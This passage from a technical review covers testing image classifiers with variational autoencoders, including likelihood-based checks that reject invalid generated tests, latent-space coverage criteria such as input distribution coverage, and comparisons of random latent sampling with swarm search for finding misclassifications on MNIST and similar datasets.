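On MNIST, the study's VAE reached an F-measure of 0.99, rejecting 0.3% of real digits and accepting 1.42% of clothing images. On SVHN, the F-measure was 0.94, with 2.4% of house numbers rejected and 6.19% of CIFAR-10 photographs accepted. The study used MNIST and SVHN because models trained on them do not show the density anomaly, so its results don't show how well the method would work with a model trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN may also be flawed. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) attributes misleading results on it to a distribution mismatch.

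### Invalid tests from three generators

Dola and colleagues then used the VAE to judge the output of three existing test generators, all run with the goal of increasing neuron coverage. DeepXplore alters an image step by step until several networks trained for the same task classify it differently. Its changes are limited by a chosen constraint, such as changing only the lighting or covering part of the picture. DLFuzz needs just one network and keeps its changes small. DeepConcolic combines symbolic reasoning about the network with actual runs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 random test images per dataset, and DeepConcolic from a single image with a 12-hour limit. The generators were run on four MNIST classifiers, with accuracies around 99%, and four SVHN classifiers, at about 95% to 96%.

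On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid by the VAE's threshold, but the rate varied widely. Every DeepConcolic test failed the check. On the MNIST networks, over 90% of DeepXplore's tests failed when it covered part of the image, and under 1% failed when it blacked out small patches. When it changed the lighting, the rate was 94% for one network, 63% for another and under 1% for the remaining two. DLFuzz's rate was between 36% and 46% on three MNIST networks, under 1% on the fourth, and 9% to 20% on SVHN.

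Invalid tests also inflated coverage. Dola and colleagues compared valid and invalid tests on neuron coverage and on the multisection, boundary and strong-activation criteria. In 72% of the comparisons, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones. A third of those comparisons come from DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests, so its invalid tests were certain to cover at least as much. For DeepXplore and DLFuzz alone, the published tables give 38 cases out of 64, or 59%, including five in which neither group covered anything. The groups also differed in size, and a larger group has more chances to activate a neuron.

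A smaller comparison avoids both problems. In a 52-neuron network, the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 69.2% of neurons and the first 100 invalid ones covered 67.3%, so neuron coverage barely distinguished the two groups. Together they covered 80.8%, so a tester guided by coverage would have counted the invalid images as progress.

An ordinary program usually checks its input first and sends malformed data to error-handling code, so bad inputs cannot raise the coverage of the main logic. A neural network has no such separate branch and processes noise and images of digits with the same neurons, so bad inputs can raise its coverage.

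### Making validity part of the search

Dola and colleagues went on to add the VAE to DeepXplore's search. DeepXplore already climbs the gradient of an objective that rewards disagreement between networks and newly activated neurons. They added the reconstruction probability with a weight λ:

new objective = DeepXplore's objective + λ · p(x|z)

At each step, the program moves the image x slightly in the direction that most increases this sum. It keeps the image once the model under test gets it wrong and the image's reconstruction probability is above the threshold. If this doesn't happen within 30 steps, the program stops working on that seed image. Dola and colleagues chose λ by trying a range of values.

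They compared this combined search with plain DeepXplore followed by the same validity filter, starting from 200 seed images per dataset. The combined search produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7, and neuron coverage was at least as high on all eight networks. Much of the MNIST gain came from three networks on which plain DeepXplore found only 1, 3 and 3 valid tests, while the combined search found 29, 54 and 56. On the fourth MNIST network, the number rose from 29 to 52. Most seeds still produced no valid tests, and on three of the SVHN networks, 200 seeds gave only about 20 valid tests per network.

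Dola and colleagues used the same VAE to guide this search and to check its results. The method "generates only valid test inputs" by construction, because the program discards any input below the VAE's threshold. A search that maximizes a score also tends to find inputs that the score overrates. If the VAE assigns high reconstruction probabilities to some kind of smudge, gradient ascent may produce smudges. The counts show that the search is more efficient at finding inputs above the threshold, which is useful if those inputs are in fact valid. Checking that would require a different measure of validity, and this experiment used only the VAE.

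### What a second model made of the tests

The study also used a second model, PixelCNN++, to classify tests from the original three generators. It was trained on the same data and its threshold was set in the same way, with F-measures of 0.99 on MNIST and 0.92 on SVHN. Both PixelCNN++ and the VAE classified every DeepConcolic test as invalid, but PixelCNN++ rejected fewer of DeepXplore's tests than the VAE did. Their results differed widely on DLFuzz, where PixelCNN++ rejected all of the MNIST tests and over 60% of the SVHN tests.

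The two checks separated digits from clothing almost perfectly but disagreed about more than half of DLFuzz's digits. This is probably because a model like PixelCNN++ predicts every pixel, while a VAE compresses the image into a few coordinates and loses some detail. Xiao and colleagues suggest this difference to explain why the two kinds of model spread their likelihoods so differently. DLFuzz makes small changes, and slightly changing many pixels could make PixelCNN++ assign an image a very low likelihood while the VAE smooths the changes away.

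Calibration may not determine a single best threshold. Suppose that real digits all score above −100 and clothing all scores below −1,000. Every threshold between the two has a perfect F-measure, so the choice among them is arbitrary, but it determines whether a slightly malformed digit scoring −400 counts as valid.

An experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, supports the same conclusion, although it concerns training a classifier rather than setting a threshold. They trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice. The examples of foreign data helped only with similar foreign data, which suggests that a threshold set using images of shirts may not work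 for a badly drawn 5.

### What testers need from a check

A density model can at best show whether an input is likely under the training distribution, not whether it is valid. Li and colleagues separate shifts that leave the label intact, such as added noise, from shifts that introduce new classes. A tester usually wants to keep inputs with the first kind of shift, because the deployed model will receive noisy images and should classify them correctly, but a strict detector rejects these inputs.

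Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, instead count a test as invalid if it is not recognisable as part of the input domain. They ran five generators on three classification tasks, and their two automatic validators accepted 84% of the tests. Human assessors found, however, that the tests did not always keep their expected labels. Dola and colleagues rejected 42%, and the difference between the two results mostly shows how much the answer depends on the generators and validators.

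Li and colleagues also have a more basic objection to density. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is foreign are proportional to

p(x | foreign) / p(x | ordinary)

and a generative model of ordinary data supplies only the bottom half. The figures from Nalisnick and colleagues make this concrete. House numbers average 2.389 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, which looks very normal, but 2.057 under a model trained on house numbers. The ratio favours "house number" by about 1,000 bits. Using the ratio, however, means knowing in advance which foreign data to expect, and a tester rarely knows what sort of malformed image a generator will come up with. A better model of the ordinary data doesn't necessarily help. When Li and colleagues deliberately degraded a density model of ImageNet features, it got steadily better at spotting foreign images. They also found that a modern diffusion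 transformer could fail completely at the task.

This objection seems right in principle, and it rules out a universal detector. A check could still work well enough on the errors a particular generator makes.

### Newer detectors and validators

The density anomaly persists in current generative models. Bomatter and colleagues trained a flow-matching model, a newer relative of Glow, on CIFAR-10, and plain log-likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.105 for telling CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. Their method, SITN, ignores the likelihood. It runs the model backwards to turn a 32 × 32 colour image into 3,072 numbers. If the image comes from the training distribution, those numbers should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. SITN uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to test whether the numbers fit that distribution, and their frequency spectrum to test whether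 they are correlated. An image is suspect if it does badly on either test.

SITN scored 0.946 against house numbers, compared with 0.782 for a correction that offsets the likelihood by the image's compressed size. SITN scored only 0.671 against faces, so the close cases remain hard. It also wrongly flags some ordinary photographs with large flat backgrounds.

For testers, the calibration may be the more valuable part. SITN needs no foreign dataset. The tester decides what share of ordinary images may be wrongly rejected, say 5%, and sets the threshold from ordinary images alone. Bomatter and colleagues prove that this controls the false-alarm rate. The guarantee doesn't limit how many invalid tests are accepted, and it doesn't protect unusual valid ones. For example, SITN scored 0.97 at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs with JPEG compression damage. That is a success by the standards of its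 field, but a tester would often want to keep those images.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes earlier fixes to likelihood, including likelihood regret, for reducing each input to one or a few numbers. Its alternative keeps more of the model's internal responses but judges inputs in batches, so it can't identify individual off-manifold tests in a suite.

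Work on testing has moved towards checks that involve people. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), recent studies combine automatic measures, such as the distance between a test and its seed image, with inspection by eye. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) present HiL-TV, a tool that computes 13 measures of how a transformed image differs from its original, including a VAE's reconstruction error. A small classifier then predicts whether the transformation is valid. When the prediction is uncertain, a person judges the transformation, and the classifier is updated with the answer.

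Ghobari and colleagues tested their method, which combines measures with questions to a person, on two datasets. The first held 6,493 photographs of South Korean power equipment to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow. Human reviewers had found only 54.2% of these valid. The second held 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 images, 80.7% of them valid. Even without the questions to a person, the combined measures were on average 15 percentage points more accurate than a threshold on VAE reconstruction error, although the researchers had tuned that threshold on human verdicts from the same dataset. They also warn that thresholds may not carry over from one dataset to another.

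To reach 96% accuracy, HiL-TV needed people to label 19.5% of the power-grid images and 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. Human labels are counted as correct, so the classifier was wrong on about 5% and 8%, respectively, of the images it classified without human help. HiL-TV also needs an original image to compare each test with, so it suits generators that alter a seed image. A test decoded from a random latent point has no original, so manifold-based testing still depends on scores like those above or on human judgement.

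Dola and colleagues also suggest installing a detector in front of the deployed network, so that the system returns an error for any input the detector rejects. The network would then need testing only on inputs that pass the detector, whether or not a person would call them realistic. The detector would need its own tests, over a much wider range of inputs.

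## How coverage is measured over the manifold

After a tester removes the invalid inputs, the encoder places each remaining test in the latent space. A coverage criterion divides this space into a finite number of regions and measures the share that contain a test. Manifold combination coverage divides the space into a full grid of cells. Input distribution coverage counts combinations of only a few coordinates at a time, because as dimensions are added, a full grid soon has more cells than any test suite could fill.

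Both measures are black-box, meaning they depend on the inputs and not on the neurons of the model under test. A tester can therefore encode a suite once and reuse the result each time developers retrain the model. Both also need little storage. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun and colleagues calculate that k-multisection coverage with 100 sections per neuron would need 1.25 gigabytes to record a single test in a network of 100 million neurons. Manifold combination coverage needs one cell number per test.

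### A grid over the latent space

Let d be the number of latent coordinates and k the number of ranges into which the tester cuts each one. Byun and colleagues define the criterion through these steps:

1. Encode the training data and place the cuts so that, in each coordinate, every range holds an equal share of the training images.
2. Encode each test x to its d coordinates, q(x).
3. Look up which range each coordinate falls in. The d range numbers together identify one cell, ρ(q(x)).
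4. Count the different cells that the suite A reaches, and divide by the number of cells in the grid:

coverage(A) = |{ρ(q(x)) : x ∈ A}| / kᵈ

Two tests in the same cell count once, so near-duplicates add nothing.

One illustration uses two coordinates, each divided into ten ranges, which gives 100 cells. A test set of 45 images of handwritten digits, which deliberately omitted 2s and 6s, landed in 34 different cells when encoded, for a coverage of 34%. When points from the empty cells were decoded, some of the images were 2s and 6s, and an empty cell near the zeros gave a 0 in an unusual style. Testers can therefore see images of what the suite lacks, which neuron coverage does not offer.

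The percentage itself is less informative. If 45 tests fell at random among 100 equally likely cells, they would cover about 36. So leaving out two of the ten digits made little difference to the score, and most of the shortfall from 100% came from having only 45 tests.

The problem grows with the number of coordinates. Byun and colleagues used d = 7 in their experiments. With k = 5 the grid has 5⁷ = 78,125 cells, and with k = 6 it has 279,936. They limited each suite to 10,000 tests, and since each test reaches only one cell, the highest possible scores were 12.8% and 3.6%. Such percentages could not serve as targets. Byun and colleagues instead used the criterion as a filter, going through a large pool of images in random order and keeping each one that reached a new cell.

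Selecting tests by manifold coverage can partly correct for a skewed pool. One measure of this compares the proportions of labels in the selected suite with those in the training data, where a score of 1 means they are identical. For the steering-angle task, whose pool came from different driving conditions, random selection scored about 0.64 and manifold coverage with k = 5 about 0.80. On digits and CIFAR-10, where the pool already held equal numbers of each class, random selection scored at least 0.976 and manifold coverage sometimes did slightly worse. This is a narrow check of how representative a suite is, because labels are only one property of an image.

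### What the empty cells mean

Byun and Rayadurgam introduced the grid in 2020, dividing each of eight latent coordinates into three ranges to give 6,561 cells. In their example, if one coordinate happened to encode stroke thickness, its three ranges would represent thin, medium and thick strokes, and full coverage would require combining each of these with every range of every other coordinate.

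They measured manifold coverage separately for each class of EMNIST digits, using the same suites whose neuron coverage was almost identical. It ranged from 14.1% for the 1s to 29.9% for the 4s, and all ten digits together reached 83.6%. They also calculated Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), between an image's class and the coverage targets it meets. It was 0.83 for manifold coverage, 0.42 for neuron boundary coverage and 0.13 for neuron coverage. The high figure is not very surprising, since a VAE trained on digits tends to put each digit in its own area, but it means the grid reflects a difference in content that neuron coverage missed.

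The MNIST training set covered only 88.8% of this grid, leaving about 730 cells empty, even though the VAE had learned the latent space from those same images. If the images' coordinates had followed the standard normal distribution exactly, each cell would have held about nine of the 60,000 images, and only about one cell would have been empty. Some of the empty cells may represent combinations that do not occur in handwriting, and others may be empty because the VAE did not match the normal distribution. A tester should not count either kind as a gap in the suite.

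### Combinations of a few coordinates

In ordinary software, the number of configurations also grows exponentially with the number of settings. Ten settings with five values each give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, configurations. In combinatorial interaction testing, testers choose a small number t and require only that, for every set of t settings, each combination of their values appears in at least one test.

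Applied to a latent space, a t-way combination fixes the ranges of t coordinates and leaves the others free. The number of such combinations is

C(d, t) · kᵗ

where C(d, t) is the number of ways to choose t coordinates out of d. (Dola and colleagues write it as C(k, t) · |P|ᵗ, with k for the number of coordinates and |P| for the number of intervals.) Every test covers one combination for each choice of t coordinates, so it covers C(d, t) of them, a share of exactly 1/kᵗ. This share does not depend on d. With seven coordinates and five ranges, one test covers one in 78,125 of the grid's cells but one in 125 of the three-way combinations, and it would still cover one in 125 if there were 60 coordinates.

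Byun and Rayadurgam mentioned a t-way version in 2020 and recommended a small t, but left its effectiveness to later work. Dola and colleagues developed one, input distribution coverage, which takes seven steps:

1. Discard the tests that an out-of-distribution detector, such as likelihood regret, rejects.
2. Encode the rest, using only the encoder's means as coordinates.
3. Drop the noise dimensions, those whose average KL divergence over a sample of real images is below 0.01.
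4. Choose a target density, such as 0.9999, and find the inner and outer radii of the shell that holds this share of a standard normal distribution. Discard any test outside the shell.
5. Cut each coordinate into intervals that are equally likely under the standard normal distribution.
6. List the different t-way combinations that the remaining tests contain.
7. Divide by the number of feasible t-way combinations.

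A combination is feasible if at least one point in the shell has it, whatever the values of that point's free coordinates. Checking every combination individually would be slow, because 63 coordinates with 20 intervals each give nearly 318 million three-way combinations.

Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the program can skip most of the combinations. Whether a point lies in the shell depends only on z₁² + … + z_d², the sum of its squared coordinates, and every coordinate has the same intervals. Any set of t coordinates therefore has the same number of feasible combinations, so the program counts them for one set and multiplies by C(d, t). Swapping intervals between coordinates doesn't change whether a combination is feasible, so with ten intervals and t = 3 the program checks 220 cases instead of 1,000. For each case, it checks whether the intervals allow a sum of squares between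 the squares of the shell's two radii. The whole count took about 1.5 seconds for the VAE with 63 coordinates.

### A worked example

Dola and colleagues demonstrate the steps on four test images for dSprites, the artificial dataset of simple shapes. One image is entirely black, and the detector rejects it. Five of the VAE's ten coordinates turn out to be noise. For the other five, a target density of 0.9999 gives an inner radius of 0.25 and an outer radius of 5.22, and the three remaining images fall between them. Cuts at −0.67, 0 and 0.67 divide each coordinate into four intervals.

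With t = 1, each interval of each coordinate must contain a test, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 targets. Three tests could meet at most 15, but some share an interval, so together they meet 11, or 55%. Two more tests can meet the other nine only because no coordinate lacks more than two intervals, so four coordinates must lack two each and the fifth must lack one. Dola and colleagues picked random points in the missing intervals, gave the noise dimensions random values, and decoded the result into two new images, which brought coverage to 100%.

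A higher t makes the target much harder to reach:

| t | Combinations in total | Covered by one test | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 160 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 640 | 10 | 64 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |

The last row is the full grid, where each test covers only one cell. The total is higher at t = 4 than at t = 5, but the number of tests needed keeps rising as kᵗ.

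Every combination in the table is feasible, so the shell does not change the totals. The same is true of most of Dola and colleagues' experiments, which used 20 intervals and t = 3. The outermost of 20 intervals begins at 1.64, so a point with three coordinates there can be as close as 2.85 to the origin, and the outer radius is at least 5 for all of their VAEs. The free coordinates can always be large enough to put the point beyond the inner radius. In these settings the shell only discards unusual tests. It would affect the denominator in a full grid over many coordinates, where a cell in the outermost interval of every coordinate can lie entirely outside the shell.

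### Four objections to the full grid

Dola and colleagues raise four objections to the grid that Byun and Rayadurgam proposed in 2020. The grid includes noise dimensions and gives credit for out-of-distribution inputs. It also counts infeasible cells in the total, which makes the coverage percentage inaccurate. The objection they consider most important is that the grid has too many cells to cover. With 20 intervals per dimension, the grid for their largest CIFAR-10 VAE would have about 10⁸¹ cells.

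The objection about size is right for latent spaces like that one. The later, fuller version by Byun and colleagues reduces this problem by using only seven coordinates, but 10,000 tests can still fill at most an eighth of the grid. It also sets the boundaries between ranges using the training data instead of an assumed normal distribution. Each range of a single coordinate therefore contains some training data, but some combinations of ranges may still be impossible.

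For noise dimensions, cuts based on the training data may make coverage less meaningful. Cuts taken from the normal distribution put the encoder's near-zero means in the two middle intervals and leave the rest empty. If each interval instead holds an equal share of the data, tiny, meaningless differences between the means spread the tests over all k intervals. Tests with no visible differences can then land in different cells and raise the coverage.

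Noise dimensions are common in some VAEs and rare in others. Dola and colleagues trained four VAEs for each dataset. Each MNIST VAE had at most one noise dimension. Two of the CIFAR-10 VAEs, one with 32 dimensions and one with 64, had 11 useful dimensions each, while another had 63 out of 64.

The filter against out-of-distribution inputs takes up nearly all the time needed to measure input distribution coverage. With likelihood regret, filtering 10,000 MNIST images took 8,216 seconds, while all the other steps together took about 5 seconds with the fastest VAE. ODIN, a faster detector that uses a classifier's confidence scores, cut the total time for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from 11,047 seconds to 893. A tester who is sure that a suite contains only real images can skip the filter, as Dola and colleagues did in the experiments that used only the datasets' own images.

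### When the data are not normal

Input distribution coverage assumes that the encoded data follow a standard normal distribution. If they do not, some intervals are nearly empty and the test suite cannot reach 100% coverage. One VAE for Fashion-MNIST had a coordinate that only just counted as useful, and Dola and colleagues report that images never reached nine of its 20 intervals (1 to 4 and 16 to 20). A fifth of all sets of three coordinates chosen from the VAE's 15 useful ones include this coordinate, so its empty intervals put 9% of all three-way combinations of intervals out of reach.

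The assumption also implies that the coordinates are independent, but in real data they may be linked. For example, heavy pen strokes might rarely occur with very small loops. A combination of coordinates can then lie inside the shell, and so count as feasible, even though no realistic image has it. The shell does not exclude such combinations because it only excludes points that are too near to or too far from the origin.

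The intervals also need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. A VAE may merge several features into one coordinate or spread one feature over several. Dola and colleagues do not interpret the coordinates, but argue that since the intervals cover the whole latent space, some combination of them must contain any feature the VAE has learned. That is enough to measure variety, but it does not guarantee that the intervals separate the important features finely. If a coordinate mostly records the position of a shape, covering its 20 intervals will require inputs with the shape in 20 positions, even if position matters little to the model under test.

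### Does the score respond to variety?

To check that the score measures variety and not just the number of tests, Dola and colleagues used dSprites, a dataset of images whose features are known. It has 737,280 images, one for each combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. They trained three kinds of VAE ten times each, divided each useful coordinate into ten intervals and set t = 3. With five useful coordinates, this gives C(5, 3) · 10³ = 10,000 combinations.

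One experiment started with a test suite that had only some values of one feature. It then enlarged the suite either with images that had a new value or with about nine times as many images of each value it already had. In one case, the suite held only the two smallest of six sizes and covered a median of 60.6% of combinations. Adding 12,288 images of a third size raised this to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the original two sizes raised it only to 63.2%.

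Before coverage levelled off, the new values raised it more than the larger number of familiar images did in 585 of 750 comparisons. The effect was statistically clear for shape, size and both positions, but not for rotation. Dola and colleagues suggest this is because a square looks the same after every quarter turn and an ellipse after every half turn. A suite with rotations up to 144 degrees already contains every distinct view of a square, so further angles add much less than the dataset's labels imply.

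This is good evidence that the score can detect variety, but dSprites is close to an ideal case. Its designers built it from five separate features, and the VAEs found five useful coordinates, whereas nobody has a list of the features that make up photographs.

In a smaller experiment on ordinary images, Dola and colleagues split the MNIST test set into left-leaning digits and all the others, and measured the coverage of each part separately with 20 intervals and t = 3. They split Fashion-MNIST into clothing and a second group of footwear and bags. For comparison, they ran mutation testing, which introduces errors into a model's training and counts how many of the resulting faulty models a test suite detects.

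| Test suite | Three-way coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, leaning left | 36.3% | 100% |
| MNIST, the rest | 32.8% | 93.3% |
| MNIST, whole test set | 59.3% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, footwear and bags | 25.2% | 91.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 36.7% | 80.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whole test set | 57.0% | 100% |

The mutation scores barely changed for digits, while coverage fell by about 40% for each part. Some of that fall is because each part has fewer images than the whole set, but the small overlap between the parts suggests that content matters too. The two coverage figures for MNIST add up to 69.1%, and the whole set covers 59.3%, so only about 10% of all combinations occur in both parts. Two random halves of 10,000 images from an exact normal distribution would share about 22%.

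Dola and colleagues also tested how the score responds to artificial tests by adding batches of 1,000, all of which had passed the filter, to the standard test sets for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The batches came from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and seven image transformations such as rotation and blur. Three-way coverage rose by at least 1% in 20 of the 25 cases, compared with 17 for one version of surprise coverage and 6 for strong neuron activation coverage. A statistical test found that input distribution coverage increased more than four neuron-based criteria did, but not more than these two. Requiring coverage to rise when tests are added is also a modest standard, because a criterion could meet it by responding to differences that do not matter.

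### The choice of VAE

The same suite gets different scores from different VAEs. Dola and colleagues drew random suites of 1,000 to 10,000 real images and measured each with four VAEs per dataset. Two were β-TCVAEs, which training pushes towards statistically independent coordinates. One was a FactorVAE, which pursues the same aim with the help of an extra network, and one was a two-stage VAE. They also measured how far the encoded images were from a standard normal distribution, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero if two distributions are identical. These are the figures for CIFAR-10:

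| VAE | Coordinates | Useful coordinates | MMD | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 32 | 11 | 0.126 | Lowest group |
| β-TCVAE | 64 | 11 | 0.136 | Lowest group |
| FactorVAE | 32 | 25 | 0.087 | Middle |
| Two-stage VAE | 64 | 63 | 0.016 | Highest |

The same order held on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the VAE that best matched a normal distribution always gave the highest coverage. This is consistent with a poor match leaving intervals that no image can reach. The two-stage VAE's much larger number of coordinates did not reduce its coverage, since a test covers 1/kᵗ of the combinations regardless of the number of coordinates.

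Dola and colleagues conclude that testers should prefer VAEs with a low MMD. This seems sensible, but it also means a coverage figure can't be interpreted without knowing which VAE produced it. Neuron coverage has a similar flaw, but with manifold coverage a tester can keep the same VAE while developers change the model, so scores remain comparable within a project.

The settings also determine what a good score is. Dola and colleagues picked 20 intervals because no test set then covered more than 80% of the combinations, which left room for new tests to raise the score. With 20 intervals and t = 3, each test covers one combination in 8,000. If n random tests come from an exact normal distribution, their expected coverage is

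1 − (1 − 1/8,000)ⁿ

which is about 71% for n = 10,000. The MNIST test set scored 59.3%. Most of the distance to 100% is therefore simply what one should expect from 10,000 random tests, and only about 12 percentage points need some other explanation, such as unreachable combinations. A tester could make coverage scores easier to interpret by giving this expected value next to them.

### Coverage over conditions that people name

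Suppose no test combines interval 3 of one coordinate with interval 17 of another. A tester has to decode some images to see what is missing, and may still be unable to describe it. The alternative is to measure coverage over features that people choose.

In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) tested a digit classifier and a simulated self-driving car. Human assessors looked at existing inputs and the system's outputs, listed the features they noticed, and rated each input on those features, usually on a five-level scale. For digits, the features were boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. The researchers then looked for a formula to calculate each feature automatically. The features became the axes of a map, and a search tried to fill each cell with the matching input that the system handled worst. A developer can see from the map whether, say, faint and broken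 digits cause more errors than bold ones.

Each name is accurate only if its formula measures the property it names. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared each formula's results with the human ratings. For digits, the correlation was 0.90 for discontinuity, 0.67 for boldness and 0.43 for rotation, but only 0.05 for smoothness, which is no better than chance. For roads, the correlations were between 0.58 and 0.66 for smoothness, complexity and orientation. They acknowledge that the method relies on experts and may be hard to apply to systems with complex inputs.

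The map also has no total number of cells fixed independently of the search. It starts empty and grows as the search finds more extreme values. If one input falls in cell (2, 3) and another in cell (5, 1), the map becomes a rectangle of 4 × 3 = 12 cells. To compare searches, the researchers rescale the maps to the lowest and highest values found by any of the searches. Input distribution coverage gets its total in advance from a normal distribution, although that total is not always right. For driving scenarios, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists another set of measures, Test Suite Instance Space Adequacy, which score a test suite's coverage and diversity relative to its input domain.

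The tester can also specify operating conditions instead of features. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) lets the tester choose several kinds of disturbance, such as blur, contrast and scale, each with levels from 0 (none) to 5 (most severe). Each combination of levels, such as "contrast 2, scale 4, blur 2", is one test, so three disturbances give 6³ = 216 tests. A test's result is the share of a labelled dataset that the model still classifies correctly after those changes. The tester can then check how well the model does over any region of settings, such as all those with blur above 2.

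One objection to existing coverage metrics is that they don't match meaningful disturbances or account for how these interact. The problem of meaning applies to latent coordinates as much as to neurons, but counting t-way combinations addresses the problem of interactions by checking that a suite includes them.

To save effort, TestifAI runs only the settings with at most two disturbances and predicts the results for the others. Of the 216 settings, one has no disturbance, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. If disturbances acted independently, their combined effect could be predicted by multiplication. A model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers correct under three separate disturbances would keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three together. Because disturbances often interact, Arif and colleagues train a random forest, a standard prediction method that averages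 many decision trees, on the results from the simpler settings.

The tests covered four image tasks and one language task. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, although this count includes the settings used for training. In the region where all three disturbances were at level 3 or above, which contained no training settings, the largest error in average accuracy was 10.9 points. Choosing the simplest settings first also gave better predictions than choosing the same number at random. With four disturbances, there are 1,296 settings. Predictions from the 171 settings with two disturbances or fewer were about as accurate as before.

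This gives some support to using a small t. Combinatorial interaction testing assumes that most failures involve only a few factors, and here the results for pairs predicted those for triples and quadruples fairly well. That assumption is less certain for latent coordinates, since a single coordinate may already mix several features.

A named grid suits requirements that are already written down, such as that a camera must work in light fog at dusk. It cannot reveal a gap along a dimension that nobody included. For example, a grid of blur, brightness and rotation will not show that a test suite has no crossed sevens. A learned latent space can show this if the training data contained enough crossed sevens for the VAE to learn how they differ from uncrossed ones.

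## Finding failures by sampling and searching a VAE's latent space

A coverage score shows which regions of the latent space a test suite has missed, but not whether the model under test fails there. To find out, a tester can decode points from the latent space and run the model on the resulting images. Generators that work this way differ mainly in how they choose the points. Random sampling is the simplest method and has been hard to outperform.

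### The basic loop

Byun and colleagues set out the loop in 2020 for their conditional two-stage VAE:

1. Pick a class label at random, say 4.
2. Choose a point u in the latent space of the second-stage VAE.
3. Decode u, together with the label, into an image.
4. Run the model under test on the image. If it answers 4, drop the image and start again.
5. If it gives any other answer, compare u with the latent points of the failures already saved for that label. If one of them lies within a set distance, drop the new image as a near-duplicate.
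6. Otherwise save the image as a test case with the label 4, and carry on until there are enough.

The images the loop saves may not be real failures. When the intended digit is a 4, the decoder may produce something that looks like a 9, which the classifier correctly labels 9, or it may produce a smudge. A person therefore has to check every saved image. Byun and colleagues argue that this takes little effort because the person only accepts or rejects a proposed label, and that the effort saved grows with the number of classes. The loop can also miss a failure if the decoder produces a 9 instead of a 4 and the classifier wrongly labels it 4, because the loop counts that label as correct.

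The duplicate check compares latent points, not images, so it works only if different points decode to different images. Two points that differ only in noise dimensions decode to the same image, so the check keeps both.

### Random sampling against swarm search

For random sampling, the program draws each coordinate of u from a standard normal distribution. Byun and colleagues compared this with a search for images that make the model uncertain, on the theory that a model is more likely to be wrong when it is unsure. To measure uncertainty, they ran the model repeatedly on the same image with different neurons switched off at random (a technique called dropout) and recorded how much its answers varied. If σ is this variation, the search's main objective is

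o₁(u) = (e^σ − 1) / (e^σ + 1)

which rises from 0 towards 1 as the uncertainty grows. A second objective, the plausibility term, is meant to stop the search from straying into regions where the decoder has had little training:

o₂(u) = Σ e^(−uᵢ²), added up over the latent coordinates.

The search looks for points where w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ is high, with the two weights set by trial. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradients. This method scatters a group of points over the space and moves them in steps. Each point's movement depends on its own path so far and on the rest of the swarm, so the points search widely at first and gradually gather at the best places found.

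Byun and colleagues ran both methods on an MNIST classifier and a Fashion-MNIST classifier until each had produced 1,000 apparent failures. They then checked the images by hand and discarded every one that was unrealistic or had the wrong label. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures, with checking times of 1.7 seconds per digit and 2.0 seconds per item of clothing.

| | MNIST, search | MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, search | Fashion-MNIST, random |
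|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,324 | 300,256 | 3,617 | 12,128 |
| Apparent failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted after checking | 310 | 663 | 542 | 687 |
| Generation time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s | 6 min 57 s |
| Generation time per accepted failure | 3.5 s | 0.5 s | 2.6 s | 0.6 s |
| The same, with checking time | 8.9 s | 3.1 s | 6.3 s | 3.5 s |

About 30% of the digits the search produced were apparent failures, compared with one in 300 random digits. But the search took about a third of a second per digit, while a random digit took about a millisecond. The search is slower because it has to run the model many times to measure uncertainty.

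The search's apparent failures were also lower in quality. People accepted 31% of them on MNIST and 54% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 66% and 69% for random sampling. Byun and colleagues attribute this to the search favoring images that made the classifier uncertain, which made the images less realistic. This is expected, since a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous enough to make even a good classifier unsure and a person reject it.

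Faster computers would not have changed the outcome. Checking 1,000 digits takes about 28 minutes, longer than either method needed to generate them. Even if the search had taken no time, each accepted failure on MNIST would have taken 5.5 seconds to check, more than the total time per failure with random sampling. On Fashion-MNIST the two would have been nearly equal, at 3.7 seconds for the search and 3.5 for random sampling. The experiment covers one classifier per task and one way of scoring points, and Byun and colleagues limit their conclusion to that scoring.

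### Does the generator avoid hard cases?

Accepted failures made up 0.22% of the random MNIST images, but the classifier got 0.85% of its validation images wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 5.7% and 7.3%. If the VAE generated images in the same proportions as the real data, the two rates should be about equal.

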